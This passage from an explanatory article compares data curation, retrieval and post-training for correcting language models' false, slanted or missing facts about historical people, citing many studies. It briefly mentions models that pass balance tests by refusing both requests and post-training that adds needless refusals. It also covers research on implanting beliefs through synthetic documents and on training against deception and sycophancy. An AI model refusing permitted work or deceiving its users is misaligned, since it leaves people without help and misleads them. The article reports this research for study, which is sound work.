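where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. A model that had learned a set made up entirely of known facts would score about 44 per cent, and one that had learned a half-and-half set about 36. On kinds of question that were absent from the training, both effects were less than half as large but pointed the same way.

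The damage was greatest in the copy trained only on unknown facts. After 50 passes through the examples, its accuracy on highly known facts was 55.8 per cent. When the team stopped training early, after five to ten passes, its accuracy was 95.6 per cent. Stopping early is an easy precaution, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts, so it is unsuitable if the aim is to add them. Filtering out the unknown facts has the same drawback.

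The best single-category training set consisted of facts that the model got right only some of the time. Training on it gave 43.6 per cent accuracy overall, compared with 40.5 per cent for highly known facts alone. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help a model use facts it partly knows, but seems a poor way to teach it new history. Training a chatbot on thousands of obscure birth dates could make it less reliable about Marconi, though the formula implies that a few dozen mixed with many familiar facts would do little harm.

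PaLM 2-S dates from 2023, and current models may learn new facts more safely. But *FLAME* (2024) reports a similar result. Its pilot study of biographies used retrieval to write training answers that were meant to be more accurate than the model's own. Training on the model's own answers nevertheless appeared to be crucial for accuracy.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research suggesting that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its reply imitates the fine-tuning examples whose answers it also hadn't learned beforehand. If those examples gave dates confidently, the model will too. Examples that answer "I don't know" should make it more likely to give that answer instead.

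### Changing a single fact

Some methods aim to correct one fact without changing anything else. A developer can look for the weights that contribute most to an answer, such as "Marconi" after "The inventor of radio was", and change them directly. A developer can also generate many documents that assume the new fact and train the model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, an experiment listed on an Anthropic research blog, this training sometimes implanted a fact as a genuine belief.

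Facts about a person depend on one another, so editing one can leave a model inconsistent. If a developer changes the year of a bishop's death from 1471 to 1474, the model may still write that his successor took office in 1471. It may also fail to answer which bishop died in 1474. In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, models failed on reversed questions like this about newly taught facts.

Teaching a model new facts can also change its answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2025 study in which newly taught answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model that had just learned to credit Popov with radio might start to name him in answers about the telephone. Tests of an edit therefore need to include rephrased and reversed questions about the fact, as well as questions about facts that follow from it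 and about similar people.

Editing suits a wrong date or an invented office. It offers little against slant or omission, because no single fact is there to replace.

### Giving the year when the day is uncertain

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to answer less precisely when their confidence is lower, instead of adding facts. The November 2026 study is unusual in testing recent models on historical people.

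The researchers took 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, which covers prominent individuals from antiquity to the present. They asked every model when and where each person was born and died, repeating each question 20 times at a temperature of 1. If at least 16 of the answers agreed on the day, the training example gave the day. If they agreed only on the year, it gave the year, and so on up to the century. If the answers had too little in common, the example was "I don't know". The researchers treated answers about places the same way, from city to continent.

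The training examples for dates came only from each model's own usual answers, so the training added no new dates. Answers from LFM, the smallest model, agreed on an exact day for 89 of its training questions, and answers from Gemma, the largest, did so for 1,318.

A small part of the training used other questions, such as who founded a company. For these, the researchers checked whether the model rated the right answer above 20 wrong ones, first at the vaguest level and then at more specific ones. They then trained it to give the most specific answer that passed.

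To score the results, they needed a measure that rewards detail and penalises error. For a correct date it is

utility = ln(1000 ÷ w) ÷ ln(1000 × 365)

where w is the length in years of the period named. A correct day earns 1, a month 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. An error costs 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure that a bishop died in 1471. Giving the year earns 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05, or about 0.46 on average. Giving the day, with probability p of being right, earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The day is the better answer only if 2p − 1 is more than 0.46, so p must exceed about 73 per cent. A model that is 60 per cent sure of the day should give the year.

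The measure penalises every error equally and gives little credit for vague answers. Oddly, a model must be more than 85 per cent sure of a century for naming it to raise its expected score, but only 65 per cent sure of a year. A date that is one day out also receives the same penalty as one that is 300 years out.

The table shows results for people excluded from training, with utility multiplied by 100. An answer with the correct year counts as accurate even if the reference gives the day.

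| Model (billions of weights) | Dates: accuracy (%) | Dates: utility | Places: accuracy (%) | Places: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2) | 13.8 → 56.0 | −73.5 → 3.5 | 31.1 → 47.6 | −34.1 → 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3) | 38.4 → 69.5 | −23.8 → 29.6 | 44.1 → 31.9 | −12.0 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 61.0 → 70.1 | 20.0 → 37.5 | 40.2 → 65.4 | −19.3 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 50.0 → 62.6 | −2.6 → 15.5 | 59.5 → 61.0 | 19.2 → 16.5 |

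Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, but much of the gain came from vaguer answers. Before training, for example, Gemma dated the film director David Lean's death to 20 April 1991. After training it gave April 1991, which is correct because he died on the 16th. Cutting each model's untrained answers to a fixed level of precision, such as the year, would have raised accuracy on dates even more. On utility, the training did better than this rule for the three smaller models, though only very slightly for LFM. For Gemma the rule did better, scoring 29.9 against 15.5 for the training.

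Whether the training helps also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. It is useful to someone who would rather have no date than a wrong one. With no penalty for errors, Qwen's score on dates would have fallen slightly after training, from 59.0 to 57.0, and all four models would have done worse on places.

To check that the gain came from the agreement among answers rather than from extra training, the researchers retrained LFM on examples that each reworded one of its own answers. Its accuracy on dates fell to 12.9 per cent. Training on the same number of examples based on agreement raised it to 58.2 per cent.

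Other remedies sometimes worked better than post-training. With a system prompt to give a broader answer when unsure, the untrained Gemma's utility on places rose from 19.2 to 33.0, twice its score after training. A developer could add such a prompt within minutes. Sampling 20 answers to each question and combining them also beat the training on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

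A model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. Gemma gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey in all 20 of its answers, and the trained model repeated that year, but he was born in 1893.

Ellinger and Groh also warn that models may give vaguer answers, or none, about people and regions with little coverage. A biography of Bismarck would then keep its exact dates, while one of an Asante king would give only decades. That is better than inventing dates, but the record would remain as unequal as before. The study covered English questions and one main training run per model.

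### Training for political balance

Correcting slant requires a different target, because developers can't look up in a reference work how warmly to describe Margaret Thatcher. They usually test for even-handedness with matched requests, such as one for an essay arguing that Thatcher's policies helped Britain and another for an essay arguing that they harmed it. A judge checks whether the model put equal effort into both. Developers can also train the model on the same pairs by rewarding answers that treat the two sides alike.

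An even-handedness score, like the 94 per cent that Anthropic reported, describes a finished model and doesn't show how much the post-training contributed. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the model with a copy that skipped the even-handedness training.

Matched requests also have limits. If the essays for and against Leopold II both leave out the Congo, a judge who only compares them will find them balanced. A model can also pass by refusing both requests. And a developer who rewarded balance everywhere, even in answers about Hitler, could repeat the mistake behind Gemini's pictures.

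Post-training made Alibaba's Qwen more favourable to China and DeepSeek's R1 less evasive, but neither case shows that it can make descriptions of a ruler meet a standard chosen in advance.

### Whether corrections carry over to other people

A correction is much more useful if it also improves answers about people who were not in the training examples. Whether it does seems to depend on what the examples teach. Learning one bishop's date of birth doesn't help a model give another's, but learning to leave out doubtful claims could improve its answers about anyone. Tian and colleagues tested their models on new people and found improvements, as did Ellinger and Groh.

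It is harder to make a trained behavior carry over to new kinds of question. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model on pairs of biographies and compared several training methods. Nearly all the methods made new biographies more accurate, but nearly all did poorly on other sets of questions. One set contained questions with false premises, like "Why did Popov share Marconi's Nobel Prize?"

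In Ellinger and Groh's tests, all four models did better on kinds of question absent from the training, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. Accuracy rose by 11 to 33 points, again partly because answers became vaguer. LFM had said that Racine wrote the *Henriade*, and after training it answered "a French author", which is correct but doesn't identify Voltaire. Gemma often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer, so the version without this training did better on the researchers' ranking of answers.

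None of these studies trained a model on a fuller account of one colonial ruler and then tested its answers about others. The closest evidence comes from research on chatbot behaviour unrelated to history. Anthropic found in May 2026 that training on examples of good behaviour is often not enough, and that teaching a model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better in situations unlike the training. By analogy, teaching a model to explain why a biography should mention forced labour might improve more answers than training it on a corrected biography of Leopold.

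Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report a clearer success. They had AI agents devise post-training for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with the user). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for leading questions such as "it was Popov, wasn't it?", but each of the ten faults already had public tests with agreed scores, and there is no such test for slant in biographies.

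Developers still can't reliably predict how far a given correction will spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists generalization among the basic questions Anthropic's interpretability team is working on, and wants tools that predict how training will shape a model.

### The three remedies side by side

A direct comparison would test data curation, retrieval and post-training in turn on the same model and the same set of little-documented people. Kandpal and colleagues tested both a change to the training text and giving the model relevant pages, but they did not test post-training. Ellinger and Groh compared post-training with prompts and repeated sampling, but not with retrieval.

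The table therefore brings together results from different studies. "Untested" means that none of the studies described so far tried that combination, though other studies may have.

| | Data curation | Retrieval | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Varied biographies of invented people raised accuracy from 10 to 97% | A retrieved passage raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 34 to 41% | Tian and colleagues cut a chat model's error rate from 25 to 17% |
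| Slant | Scripted news made answers kinder to a government; untested as a correction | Pooled state media made answers on territories more consistent, but less like Wikipedia's | Made Qwen favour China; untested as a correction |
| Omission | Untested | Books filled out thin Wikipedia articles | Retraining reduced DeepSeek's evasions; rewarding accuracy alone shortens answers |
| Visibility | Models recognised physicists more often after they got a Wikipedia page | Untested | Untested for names; Gemini's pictures overcorrected |
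| Cost | Very high for a separate retraining, modest within a planned one | Low per correction, but every search uses computing | Low for small models |
| Speed | Months, until the next model | Days, once a good page exists | Hours or days, plus testing |
| Side effects | Lost facts, shifts on other subjects | Bad pages replace right answers | Less detail, needless refusals, new errors elsewhere |

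The remedies can't be ranked by these percentages, because the models, questions and starting points all differ. The 97 per cent figure, for instance, comes from a small model trained only on invented biographies.

Post-training takes less computing than it once seemed to. Ellinger and Groh trained their two smaller models on one consumer graphics card and the two larger on a single data-centre processor, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study used training runs of about 30 minutes. A company's largest model needs far more computing, and checking for new errors takes longer than the training.

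The remedies also affect one another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a pretrained model on additional documents about badly behaved AI. The model behaved worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after later post-training in reasoning. Waight and colleagues similarly found that Chinese post-training examples weakened the effect of scripted news. A developer who adds memoirs or translated scholarship to the training text should therefore test the finished assistant as well as the base model.

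Added documents can also have a lasting effect by changing what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles their developer wanted them to follow, then gave them all the same post-training. Models trained on documents about different principles could end up with different values. Documents on how historians weigh evidence might similarly change what a model learns from a few corrected biographies, though the experiment did not test this.

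Retrieval and post-training are more obviously complementary. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates errors in what a model remembers from answers that are unfaithful to a source it has been given. Retrieval addresses the first kind of error, and post-training can discourage the second.

In the earlier example of the obscure bishop, 15 per cent of searches found only a bad page, and 18.5 per cent of the model's answers were wrong. If post-training taught the model to decline to answer in four out of five cases when the page is bad, wrong answers would drop to about 7 per cent, while right answers would fall only from 81.5 to 80.9 per cent. The gain depends on the model recognising a bad page, which is easy with an irrelevant page about a swimmer called Popov but harder with a polished official biography that leaves out a massacre.
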